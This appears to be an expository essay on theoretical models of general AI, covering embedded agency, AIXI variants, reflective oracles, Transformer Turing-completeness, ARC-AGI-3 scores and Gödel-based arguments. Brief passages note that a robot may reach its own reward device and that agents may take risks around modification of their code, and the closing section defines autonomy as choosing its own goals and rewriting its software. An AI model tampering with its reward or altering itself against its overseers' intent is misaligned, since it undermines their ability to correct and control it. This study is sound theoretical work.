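A fair test of NARS would run all the agents on the same hardware, but none of the test questions could damage that hardware. Hutter's model protects every agent in this way. The environment can neither read nor change the agent's work tape, and the agent's machine keeps working whatever happens outside. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating them.

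A robot, by contrast, keeps its memory in the world it acts on. A fall can damage that memory, an intruder can read or copy it, and an engineer can replace the program. The robot may also be able to reach the device that issues its rewards. Its computation uses electricity and gives off heat, so a long calculation changes the world it is about. Theorists call an agent embedded if the world it acts on also computes it and can change it.

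Suppose a robot has a lifetime of ten cycles and two buttons. Pressing B always gives a reward of 1/2. Pressing A gives a reward of 1 but burns out the robot's processor, so it can never press anything again. The total reward is 5 if the robot presses B every time, and 1 if it starts with A. AIXI plans by working out how the environment would respond to every possible sequence of presses. If its hypothesis correctly describes the buttons but nothing else, the predicted total for ten presses of A is 10. The hypothesis takes the agent's actions as input and doesn't predict them, so it omits that the last nine presses will never happen. A hypothesis on which all rewards stop after the first A would lead to the right choice, but it represents the loss of the processor as an odd rule about rewards, which the robot cannot learn by trial and error.

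In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) warn that an agent may take great risks if it doesn't recognise that something outside it could alter its memory or hardware. They add that AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine cannot predict, even in principle, that people will later give them better code.

### Moving the agent onto the world's tape

Orseau and Ring move the agent into the world in two stages. In the first, space embedding, the agent's code and memory are part of the environment. In each cycle the agent proposes a program to run next, and the environment returns the program that will run, which may be different. A machine outside the environment still does the agent's computing, with no time limit. Even so, no agent can eventually do as well as every other agent in all environments, because an environment that can read the agent's code can always give a reward of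 0 to one particular agent and 1 to all others.

The second stage, space-time embedding, removes the outside machine, so that the environment itself computes the agent. Orseau and Ring then define the best agent as follows, with the notation slightly simplified:

```
best agent = the starting program π_1, of at most l bits, with the highest V(π_1)

V(π_1…π_(t−1)) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_1…π_(t−1)) × [γ_t × u(π_1…π_t) + V(π_1…π_t)], over all π_t
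```

Here π_t is the content of the agent's part of the world at time t, and ρ is the probability that the world turns the earlier contents into π_t. The function u gives the utility of the sequence so far, and γ_t is the weight given to time t.

Hutter's equation has a maximum for every cycle because the agent chooses an action in every cycle. Orseau and Ring's equation has only one, over the starting program. Everything after that is a sum, because the rules of the world determine what the program does. They conclude that the only genuine choice belongs to whoever writes the starting program, and they note that the programmers are part of the world too. The equation needs no limit on computing time, since the world determines how much computation the agent gets. It does need the length limit l, because otherwise the best starting program might be infinitely long, but the agent may grow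 past that limit after the start.

| Model | What computes the agent | Can the world change its code? | What is optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | an outside machine without limits | no | each action |
| Bounded optimality | a given machine outside the world | no | the program |
| Space embedding | an outside machine without limits | yes | the starting program |
| Space-time embedding | the world | yes | the starting program, up to l bits |

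Orseau and Ring picture the world as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine uses this tape like any other work tape. They also describe an agent in the Game of Life, a grid of live or dead cells in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart. Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart.

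Suppose that gliders destroy a bare heart with probability 1/10 in each step, and a heart behind a wall with probability 1/50. The bare heart lasts 10 steps on average and the protected one 50. If these are the only designs that fit into l bits, and all steps have equal weight, the optimal agent includes the wall, although no part of the agent calculates a utility or chooses an action. In a more varied world with a larger l, survival might require a pattern that learns.

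Once the grid starts to change, the agent's boundary soon becomes unclear. The heart may drift away from its original cells, and parts of the first square may end up in other patterns. After the start, π_t is only whatever part of the world the utility function depends on, and the designer can extend that part to the whole grid. Where an agent ends, and what it means for it to die, then depend on which part the designer chooses. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, uses the same equation with human brain states in place of programs to discuss cases such as teleportation and mind-uploading.

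The equation doesn't help anyone find the best program. It requires ρ, a description of the universe, and Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into it. The framework seems to Wyeth and Hutter to capture every problem of embedded agents, but it assumes so little that they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

Orseau and Ring also bypass the question of how an agent should reason about itself, because they compare starting programs by their results and select the best. According to *New paper* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, MIRI's Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed in a model based on formal logic that an agent which treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the world can put off an important task forever. Suppose the agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. If it can prove that tomorrow's version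 will ensure the button is pressed, it has no reason to press it today. Tomorrow's version reasons in the same way, so the button is never pressed. If the agent instead doesn't accept a later version's proof as enough reason to trust a conclusion, it may be unable to approve even a harmless change to its own code.

### What runs the program?

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) argues that software has no behaviour until something interprets it. The bits 01000001, for example, can stand for the number 65, the letter A or an instruction to a processor. Bennett writes performance as f3(f2(f1)), where f1 is the software, f2 the interpreter and f3 the world. Any claim about f1 alone is therefore incomplete. He calls making such claims computational dualism, after Descartes, who held that mind and body were different substances that interacted through the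 pineal gland. He sees AIXI's dependence on a reference machine as an example of this dualism.

The objection applies to inferring how capable a superintelligent program would be from its code alone. Orseau and Ring's equation doesn't permit this inference, because the value of a starting program depends on ρ, and therefore on the world that runs it. The objection doesn't apply where Hutter uses "policy" to mean a function from histories to actions, because that function defines the behaviour, and it is what the Legg–Hutter measure scores.

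Bennett's own proposal drops the boundary between agent and environment. He begins with the possible states of the world and treats a fact as the set of states in which it holds. A particular body can register or bring about only some facts, which form its vocabulary. A task is a set of inputs and the outputs that count as correct, and a policy is a constraint on outputs. The agent should choose the weakest policy that fits the examples so far, meaning the one that permits the most outputs overall, even if its description is long.

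Bennett cites a proof that no rule for choosing a policy needs fewer examples than choosing the weakest, and experiments in which weak policies generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of simple ones. But the proof treats all tasks in a vocabulary as equally likely, which is an assumption about the world, as a prior is. Finding the best result for any possible body would also require searching an infinite space of vocabularies, as Bennett acknowledges.

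### Why AIXI has no hypothesis for another AIXI

Even if nothing can damage AIXI, it has trouble with any world that contains an agent like itself. The proof of Solomonoff's convergence theorem requires the true environment μ to have a positive weight w(μ) in the mixture ξ, so that

```
ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) × μ(x), for every history x
```

The limit on the total prediction error grows as this weight shrinks, and at a weight of 0 the theorem guarantees nothing.

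In game theory, an agent has a grain of truth if its beliefs give the true environment a positive weight. When two AIXIs play a game against each other, each one's moves are part of the other's environment. AIXI's hypotheses include only environments that programs can generate, and no program can compute AIXI's actions, so the true environment is not among either player's hypotheses and neither has a grain of truth.

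AIXI still maximises expected reward under its prior, because Hutter defined it that way. The proof fails when it moves from the prior to the world, because the inequality no longer gives a positive lower limit. A result by the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer no longer applies either. They showed that if players have a grain of truth and reply optimally to their beliefs, repeated play brings them close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. AIXI players might still predict each other well in practice, since some computable hypothesis might come close enough.

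Adding the missing opponent to the list doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two players of rock, paper, scissors each believe that the other always makes the same move. Each player's best reply is to watch for that move and then beat it. Neither player's list of possible opponents includes one that does this, so a theorist adds it to both. But a player can exploit an opponent that learns this predictably, so the best reply changes, and the new one is again on neither list. The theorist needs a list that already contains the best replies to the opponents on it.

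### An oracle for questions about its own users

Theorists often study incomputable objects by giving Turing machines an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. A halting oracle, for example, reports whether an ordinary program will stop. But machines that use this oracle have a halting problem of their own, and only a stronger oracle can solve it. Repeating this gives an endless hierarchy of oracles, and an agent could always be one level above the worlds it considers.

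In 2015, Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided the need for ever-stronger oracles by defining a reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that use the same oracle. Each question is whether a given machine will output 1 with a probability above a given number p. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

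The random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a machine queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no".

| Oracle's answer | Machine's probability of outputting 1 | Is the answer allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| always yes | 0 | no |
| always no | 1 | no |
| yes or no, with equal chances | 1/2 | yes |

An agent can use such an oracle to choose between two actions, A and B, whose values lie between 0 and 1. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + (value of A − value of B)/2, and queries the oracle on whether that probability is above 1/2. In the example with two buttons and three programs, starting with A was worth 21/13 over two cycles and starting with B was worth 16/13. Per cycle, these values are 21/26 and 16/26, so the machine outputs 1 with probability 31/52, or about 0.6. The oracle returns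 "yes", and the agent presses A.

The hypotheses of this reflective version of AIXI are all the worlds that machines with the oracle can generate. The agent needs only ordinary computation and the oracle, so these worlds include ones with several such agents. If two actions have equal value, the oracle's random answer makes the agent's choice random. Equally capable agents need to be able to choose randomly in a game like rock, paper, scissors, where a player whose next move is certain will lose to an opponent that predicts it.

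With this repair, the oracle must answer questions even about machines that never output anything. It can divide their missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1 arbitrarily, so these machines affect the agent's predictions in ways unrelated to their simplicity. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the predictions still converge in computable worlds.

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that at least one such oracle is limit computable, so a program can approximate it. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because AIXI is limit computable only with a margin of error. They think its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how such an agent would regard improvements to its own code.

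### One distribution for actions and rewards

A much simpler repair is to leave out the oracle and apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole history, including actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that generate a single sequence of alternating actions and responses. Researchers had generally assumed this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis of it.

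Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in about the simplest environment possible, where the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1. A typical history is 00110011, in which every second bit repeats the one before it. Ordinary AIXI learns this whatever actions it takes, because "copy the action" is one of its hypotheses. But they prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never converges on the right prediction.

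In joint AIXI, a hypothesis also gains weight by predicting the agent's actions. Suppose there are only two hypotheses. The first treats the actions as coin tosses that the rewards copy perfectly, so it assigns each cycle a probability of 1/2. The second assigns a probability of 0.9 to each action and 0.9 to the reward copying it, or 0.81 per cycle. If the second keeps predicting the actions correctly, its weight relative to the first grows by a factor of 1.62 per cycle, or more than 15,000 over 20 cycles. Joint AIXI would then give the right reward a probability of only about 0.9, however many cycles it observed. In the full mixture, one would expect a third hypothesis to combine the good predictions of actions with perfect copying. But the theorem shows that for some incomputable sequences of actions, even the full mixture doesn't correct the error.

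Part of the trouble is that Solomonoff's mixture allows for the possibility that the sequence stops, so its probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. If it gives the copied bit 0.60 and the other bit 0.01, rescaling them to add up to 1 raises the first to about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter show that with this rescaling, the predictions of joint AIXI converge to the truth in every deterministic computable environment that never stops responding, whatever actions the agent takes. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but this is an open problem.

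Neither result establishes how joint AIXI would behave. Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary picks the actions, because they have no useful guarantee about which actions joint AIXI would pick. Joint AIXI might never produce one of the bad sequences. They conclude that the difficulty of proving anything about this agent justifies Hutter's original decision to predict only the environment's responses.

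### Agents that treat their own actions as evidence

In November 2025, Alexander Meulemans, Hutter and colleagues, most of them at Google, combined joint prediction with an oracle in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which is a single program that generates both the agent's actions and everything it observes. When the agent acts, it learns something about which universe it is in.

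The paper applies this to a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one agent. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent always gains 1 by defecting. An embedded agent that knows it is facing a copy expects the copy to make the same choice, so it compares 2 with 1 and cooperates.

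The agent can cooperate without being certain that the other player is a copy of it. Suppose it believes that the other player is a copy with probability q, and that a player who isn't a copy cooperates half the time. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 1 + q and defecting has one of 2 − q, so the agent cooperates if q is above 1/2.

The universal prior favours universes in which agents share code, because shared code takes fewer bits to describe. If two unrelated agents take 1,000 bits each, a universe with both needs about 2,000 bits for them. Two copies of one agent need only a little over 1,000, so that universe's weight is larger by a factor of nearly 2^1000, other things being equal. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under Solomonoff's prior, an agent's beliefs about itself and about the rest of the world are never completely independent.

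Cooperation also depends on a disputed choice of decision theory. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the best expected outcome, conditional on the agent taking it. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, and one agent's choice does not cause its copy's choice. Meulemans and colleagues adopt a version of the evidential rule, partly because it gives agents new ways to reach cooperation and partly because current prediction models estimate the kind of conditional probability it uses. Someone who accepts the causal rule can accept all their theorems about prediction and still defect.

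Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles and a new device, the reflective universal inductor, to include agents that are part of the world they model among those agents' own hypotheses. The inductor is a universal mixture over programs that can query an oracle about the mixture's predictions. They prove that the inductor exists.

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
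| Typical question | Will this machine output 1 with a probability above p? | Does the mixture give this next bit a probability above p? |
| Machines that never answer | may add arbitrary predictions | add nothing |
| Prior | agents may have different ones | all agents share one |
| Planning | unlimited horizon | a finite number of steps, with a small error |

With either device, the agents' hypotheses include a world that contains several of these agents, provided that the rest of the world can also run on a machine with the oracle. Their predictions about each other and themselves then converge to the truth. Their behaviour approaches an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is nearly the best reply to its own beliefs, and those beliefs nearly match the true probabilities of what will happen. The agents can remain wrong about what would follow from actions that nobody takes. Agents that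 use the inductor must also plan further ahead as time passes, with errors that shrink towards zero.

The result can fail if the agents always plan the same number of steps ahead. Meulemans and colleagues construct a counterexample using dogmatic beliefs, as Leike and Hutter did against AIXI. The counterexample also applies to Self-AIXI, which always looks one step ahead. Catt and colleagues had conjectured that an assumption behind Self-AIXI's convergence to AIXI holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses. The counterexample disproves this for Solomonoff's prior. Another assumption behind the convergence is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among its hypotheses. This can be met, but the known constructions use an oracle.

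### What an oracle cannot fix

The proofs that AIXI-like agents can predict themselves and their equals all assume an oracle machine, which is more powerful than any computer. Both the agents and their environments have access to the oracle, so the environments can contain the agents and the agents can still model the environments. Without the oracle, computing time becomes the obstacle. If two equally fast programs try to predict each other by exact simulation, each simulation contains another simulation, and neither program finishes. A real program has to use a rougher model of its equal, and the convergence theorems don't determine how good that model will be.

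Damage to the processor is a separate problem that a stronger machine doesn't solve. In their theorems, Meulemans and colleagues build the true universe by joining an agent's policy to an environment, so the agent always acts as its policy prescribes, even if the two programs are parts of one larger program. In the robot example, this means the processor would still work after the first press of A. Orseau and Ring allow the world to destroy the processor, but they leave the search for a program that would avoid button A to a designer who already knows ρ.

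## Does a universal computer make a general agent?

Even without an oracle, an ordinary computer can run any program that fits into its memory. Whether that gives it all the generality an agent needs depends on what "general" means. The same question arises for neural networks. A system is Turing-complete if, given unlimited memory and time, it can compute whatever a Turing machine can. Theorists have proved that several versions of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, are Turing-complete.

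### Compute, learn, learn quickly

A system can be general in what it can compute once someone gives it the right program. It can also be general in what it can learn, meaning which programs it can find from its own experience. Two systems that learn the same things may still need different amounts of experience.

A universal Turing machine can compute anything computable, so it could play chess or translate Finnish if someone wrote a suitable program on its tape. With a blank tape it does neither, and it will never learn to, because its rules include no way of turning experience into programs.

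Adding a learning rule doesn't help a system generalise if the rule gives equal weight to every possibility that fits the data. Suppose a system has to learn the right yes-or-no answer to every 10-bit input. There are 1,024 inputs, so there are 2^1024 possible sets of answers, and the system can represent them all. After it has seen the answers to 1,000 inputs, 2^24 sets (about 17 million) still fit, and for each of the 24 unseen inputs exactly half of them give "yes". A system that weights these sets equally has learned nothing about the unseen inputs. To generalise, it must give some sets more weight than others, as Solomonoff's predictor gives more weight to short programs, and such a weighting can be wrong for a particular world.

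A system may also learn the right thing very slowly. MC-AIXI-CTW, the working approximation of AIXI, needed five million cycles to master a poker game with three cards. At one cycle a minute, day and night, that would take a person nine and a half years.

The argument from Turing-completeness assumes that some Turing machine could produce any intelligent behaviour. A Turing-complete architecture can imitate that machine, so some configuration of the architecture behaves intelligently. The assumption is open to dispute, and *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) defines AI as the study of whether, and how far, cognition is computable. Even if the assumption is true, the argument shows only that a good configuration exists. The same reasoning applies to BF, a programming language with eight symbols, so it gives no reason to prefer a neural network. An agent also doesn't strictly need to be Turing-complete,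 since no physical computer has unlimited memory.

### How a Transformer can imitate a Turing machine

A Transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It passes the sequence through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gathers information from other positions in the sequence and combines it at each position.

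Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, showed how to choose the weights so that each output of the network corresponds to one step of a given Turing machine. The network doesn't store the tape. It keeps a record of the steps so far and works out from this record what the tape must contain. For the machine in the first section that adds one to 1011, the record would look like this, with the squares numbered from the left:

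| Step | Square | Read | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

One layer applies the machine's rules, and attention then adds up the moves to find where the head is. Another layer finds the most recent step at which the head was on that square and copies the symbol written then. If the head returned to square 3, for example, the network would copy the 0 written at step 2. The construction needs only four layers and, for a machine with two states and three symbols, vectors of 27 numbers.

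The proof depends on unlimited precision. The network represents positions by fractions such as 1/t, where t is the number of steps, and these get closer together as t grows. After a million steps, neighbouring fractions differ by about a trillionth, which takes about 40 bits to detect, and no fixed number of bits is enough for runs of every length. The proof also replaces the usual attention, which spreads over many positions, with a "hard" version that attends only to the best match.

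Pérez and colleagues prove that their Transformer is no longer Turing-complete if its precision is fixed. Without positional information, the network gives the same output for any two inputs with the same proportions of symbols. It can't distinguish "ab" from "aabb", so it can't check whether the number of a's is even. Fixed precision allows only finitely many position labels, which have the same effect as a larger alphabet, so the proof still applies when positions are included.

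### Steps, precision and memory

Language models often do better when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much these steps add to what a transformer can compute.

Suppose someone swaps five cups many times and the network has to give their final order. If it answers at once, it has the same number of layers no matter how many swaps there are. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no choice of weights can then solve the problem for every number of swaps. With a chain of thought, the network can write down the order after each swap, so each step involves only one swap. The table shows what the network can solve for an input of n tokens.

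| Intermediate tokens | If n = 1,000 | Problems the network can solve |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | only ones that shallow circuits can solve in parallel |
| in proportion to log n | about 10 | at most those that need memory in proportion to log n |
| in proportion to n | 1,000 | all those a finite-state machine can solve, such as the cups, and some others |
| any power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | exactly those a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of n |

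The proofs allow the number of bits to grow with the logarithm of the sequence length, a much weaker requirement than unlimited precision. The positive results also need idealised attention and a small change to the standard design. Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running a large model for the number of steps in the last row would probably be impractical.

Later work reduces these requirements further. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) keeps the precision fixed and instead lets vector length grow with log n. With T intermediate tokens, such a network can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can. The constructions in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) use ordinary attention, and the precision of its weights has to grow only with the logarithm of the logarithm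 of the number of steps, which is about 6 for 10^18 steps.

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) fixes both the precision and the number of weights, so only the context window, the text the network can read at once, has to grow. Earlier proofs needed a window as long as the whole computation, but here it grows only with the memory the computation uses. However, the network has to generate more tokens. If a Turing machine uses 1,000 squares of tape and takes a million steps, then, ignoring constant factors, the window shrinks from a million tokens to 1,000, but the network generates about 1,000 tokens for each step, or a billion in all.

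The same paper proves that a single network of this kind can compute any computable function if its prompt describes a Turing machine for that function. Like the blank universal machine, the network still needs someone to supply the program, with the prompt serving as its tape.

### Turning a language model into a universal machine

These proofs use weights chosen for the purpose. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) instead uses an existing Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, without changing its weights. Schuurmans connected the model to an external memory and wrote one prompt for each of the 15 states of a small universal Turing machine. In each cycle, simple software fetches a prompt, inserts the symbol under the head and passes the text to the model. The model's reply specifies what to write, where to move and which prompt comes next.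 The machine has only two symbols, so Schuurmans had to check at most 30 combinations of state and symbol to confirm that the model would imitate it exactly.

One could object that the external memory and the software perform an important part of the computation. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) therefore removed the separate memory in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. Their system keeps one long string of symbols. The model reads the first two and produces one or two new ones. The system adds these to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. With 2,027 rules, this system can imitate a universal Turing machine, and one fixed prompt got Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply every rule correctly.

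The method is extremely slow because the model sees only the front of the string, so the whole string has to pass through it repeatedly. For a string of n symbols, moving the simulated head one square left takes 2n calls to the model, while moving it one square right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. With 100 symbols, that is 200 calls to go left and 980,400 to go right.

Schuurmans and colleagues also prove that a 4-gram model can be universal in the same sense as Gemini. Such a model is a table of sequences of up to four tokens, a technique that is decades older than the Transformer and produces very poor text. Universality therefore cannot explain why Gemini is more capable than a 4-gram model.

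Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, question whether most of the proofs concern a single model. If the window or the precision must grow with the input, the proof applies to a family of models, with larger models for longer inputs. A deployed language model has a fixed window and precision. When the text outgrows the window, other software selects the model's next input. The paper shows that this software largely determines what the whole system can compute.

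| What the software does with long text | Equivalent machine |
|---|---|
| replaces older text with a short summary | at most a machine with a fixed amount of memory |
| adds one new token to the end and moves the window along by one | a Turing machine with memory in proportion to the input |
| does the same with up to two new tokens at a time | any Turing machine |
| lets the model read and write an external memory | any Turing machine |

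A system that summarises cannot check whether two arbitrarily long strings are equal, because at some point the summary has no room for the first string. The system in the second row adds one token for each one it removes, so its string stays at its original length and its memory is limited, unlike that of the system in the third row. If the software lets the model run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whatever the model. The fixed limit in the first row may still be very high. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a window of a million tokens can hold 10^5,000,000 different texts.

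### Does training find the program?

If no choice of weights solves a problem, training can't solve it either. But even when suitable weights exist, training may not find them. Pérez and colleagues, Merrill and Sabharwal, and Cui and colleagues all warn that their positive results don't show what a network can learn.

*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) presents software that turns the rules of a Turing machine directly into the weights of a network. One example network checks whether brackets are balanced, and it works without any training. Bates leaves open whether training would find these weights, or even leave them intact.

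His library also includes a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and stores its whole memory in the digits of a few numbers. With unlimited precision, it is Turing-complete. One version's rounding error grows 40-fold each time it removes a symbol from memory, so on a real computer with 53 bits of precision, that version is reliable for only nine removals and can check strings of up to eight brackets.

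Training does sometimes find a suitable program. In the experiments in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, networks became far more accurate when they wrote out intermediate steps, and the gain was largest for networks with few layers. The tasks included combining permutations, which the cup problem requires. But these tasks have an obvious sequence of steps to write down.

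Generalising to longer sequences is a harder test, and the Transformers that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on short sequences failed it. The architecture could express a method that works at both lengths, at least with a longer context window, but training did not produce one.

### Counting what it takes to acquire a skill

François Chollet, the AI researcher mentioned earlier, built his measure of intelligence around the amount of experience a system needs. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill with built-in knowledge or training data. He measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Much simplified, its score on one task is

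```
generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)
```

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised. All three quantities are calculated from program lengths. Prior knowledge, for example, depends on how much the system's initial state shortens the description of a solution. The full measure is an average over many tasks, weighted by their importance.

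Suppose two systems start with prior knowledge of 0.1 and reach the same skill on a task of difficulty 0.6. If one needs experience of 0.1 and the other 0.5, they score 3 and 1 on Chollet's measure. Unlike the Legg–Hutter measure, Chollet's would give a low score to a giant table of answers, because it counts the table's contents as prior knowledge. But it is no easier to calculate, because no program can find the shortest description of a solution.

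Chollet therefore also published a practical test, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Its latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people can solve all of the games, while the best AI model at the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

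The scores have since risen quickly. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that the model scored 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, so the foundation uses it to compare models. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

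Changing the harness changed the score by 37 percentage points, which fits the argument by Cui and colleagues that context management deserves as much attention as the network. However, their theorems concern inputs of unlimited length and don't predict test scores. The 99.9% score measures the model and OpenAI's context features together, so a fair comparison with another company's model would have to give that model equally good software.

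Neither result is a score on Chollet's measure. The scoring counts a player's actions during the test but not the model's earlier training, which Chollet's measure would include in the denominator as prior knowledge. Keeping the test games secret makes it harder to train on them directly, but nobody knows how much a model has learned from similar games. The results are still strong evidence against the view that such models cannot adapt to unfamiliar tasks, though the foundation does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

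### Does Gödel's theorem rule out a thinking machine?

Some critics use the theory of computation to argue that no computer could be generally intelligent, however fast it learned. The philosopher J. R. Lucas based such an argument on Gödel's incompleteness theorem in 1961, and Penrose later popularised a version of it.

Lucas argues that any machine that is consistent and can do simple arithmetic must be an instance of a formal system, with axioms and rules of inference. Gödel showed how to write a statement of arithmetic, G, which amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". If the system proved G, it would have proved something false, so a consistent system cannot prove G, and G is therefore true. Lucas concludes that no machine is an adequate model of the mind, because people can see that G is true but the machine cannot prove it.

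Wang accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that it applies to a learning system. The systems Gödel considered start from fixed axioms, draw only conclusions that follow from them, and never contradict themselves. A learning system keeps getting new information, makes guesses and may hold conflicting beliefs. A spam filter, for example, may reverse its verdict after a correction. If a learning system includes a formal system for arithmetic, it can reason about that system from outside, as a mathematician does, and accept G.

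Lucas answered that the hardware is still deterministic, so a formal system must describe it. Wang replied that a description of the machine's initial state can become false as the machine runs, whereas an axiom cannot. This answers Lucas as long as the machine keeps receiving new information. It is less convincing for a machine that receives nothing after it starts and never withdraws a statement. A program could list everything that machine will ever assert, and if the list is consistent and includes enough arithmetic, some true statement is missing from it.

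An objection from the philosopher Hilary Putnam covers that case too. G is true only if the system is consistent, and an ordinary formal system for arithmetic can itself prove "if this system is consistent, then G". To know more than the machine, a person would have to know that the machine is consistent, which is hard to establish for a large program and harder for one as complex as a mind.

People have the same kind of blind spot. Wang quotes C. H. Whitely's example, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself. Few would conclude from this that Lucas was less intelligent than his readers.

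Rapaport argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable, and that no such argument is generally accepted the way the proof about the halting problem is. He infers that there is no known logical reason why AI must fail. This leaves open whether anyone can find the right program and whether it would run fast enough to be useful.

### Is learning to be human-like intractable?

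*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by Iris van Rooij and colleagues, accepts that the right program may exist but claims that no machine could learn it in a reasonable time.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and draw as many examples of human behaviour as she has time for. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program of limited length that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance would. They show that a fast general method for this task would also solve a problem that complexity theorists already believe to be hard. That problem is to decide, from examples drawn from an unknown source, whether some short program predicts them perfectly or no such program does much better than guessing. Under a standard assumption, no method can do this in polynomial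 time. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable.

Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data, namely that the source of the examples is arbitrary. The theorem therefore rules out a method that works for every possible source, including sources built to hide their pattern, as a good cipher does. Human behaviour is one particular kind of source, and it may be much easier to learn than those.

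Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. The first is defining "human-like" precisely enough to prove that human behaviour is among the hard cases. The second is accounting for the biases of a particular learning system, meaning the patterns it tends to prefer. The example with 10-bit inputs shows why these biases matter. No learner can do better than chance on the unseen inputs if every set of answers is possible, but if the true answer is always the first bit, a learner that prefers simple rules is likely to find that rule after a handful of examples.

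The reply removes one reason to think that human-like intelligence can't be learned in practice, but it doesn't establish that it can. How hard human behaviour is to learn remains an empirical question.

### What a worst-case limit leaves open

The halting problem, the intractability theorem and Hutter's proof that no agent does well in every environment all concern methods that must succeed in every case. Such a theorem can hold even if the failures are rare or never come up in practice. Despite the halting problem, it is easy to prove that the machine that adds one to 1011 halts. Similarly, no known method quickly finds the shortest route through many cities in every case, but delivery firms plan good routes every day. They can accept a route that is 1% too long, and real maps have a structure that the hardest cases lack.

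These theorems apply to people too. Nobody can decide the halting problem for every program, so a machine's inability to do so doesn't set it apart from a person. To rule out a general agent, a critic would need to find a limit that stops a machine from doing the tasks people can do as accurately as people do them.

Worst-case computing requirements do rule out some methods, especially exhaustive search. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year through better hardware, larger investments and more efficient algorithms. If this continued for a decade, developers would have ten billion times as much as now. A search through all programs up to a given length, like the one in AIXItl, could then cover programs only about 33 bits longer, or roughly four typed characters.

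## What does the ideal agent show about autonomy?

A system could learn every task that people can do and still do each one only on request, so whether it is autonomous is a separate question. Autonomy has at least three senses: acting without step-by-step instruction, choosing one's own goals, and changing oneself. A delivery robot is autonomous in the first sense if it finds its own way to an address its owner gives it, in the second if it decides to watch birds instead of delivering parcels, and in the third if it rewrites its navigation software.

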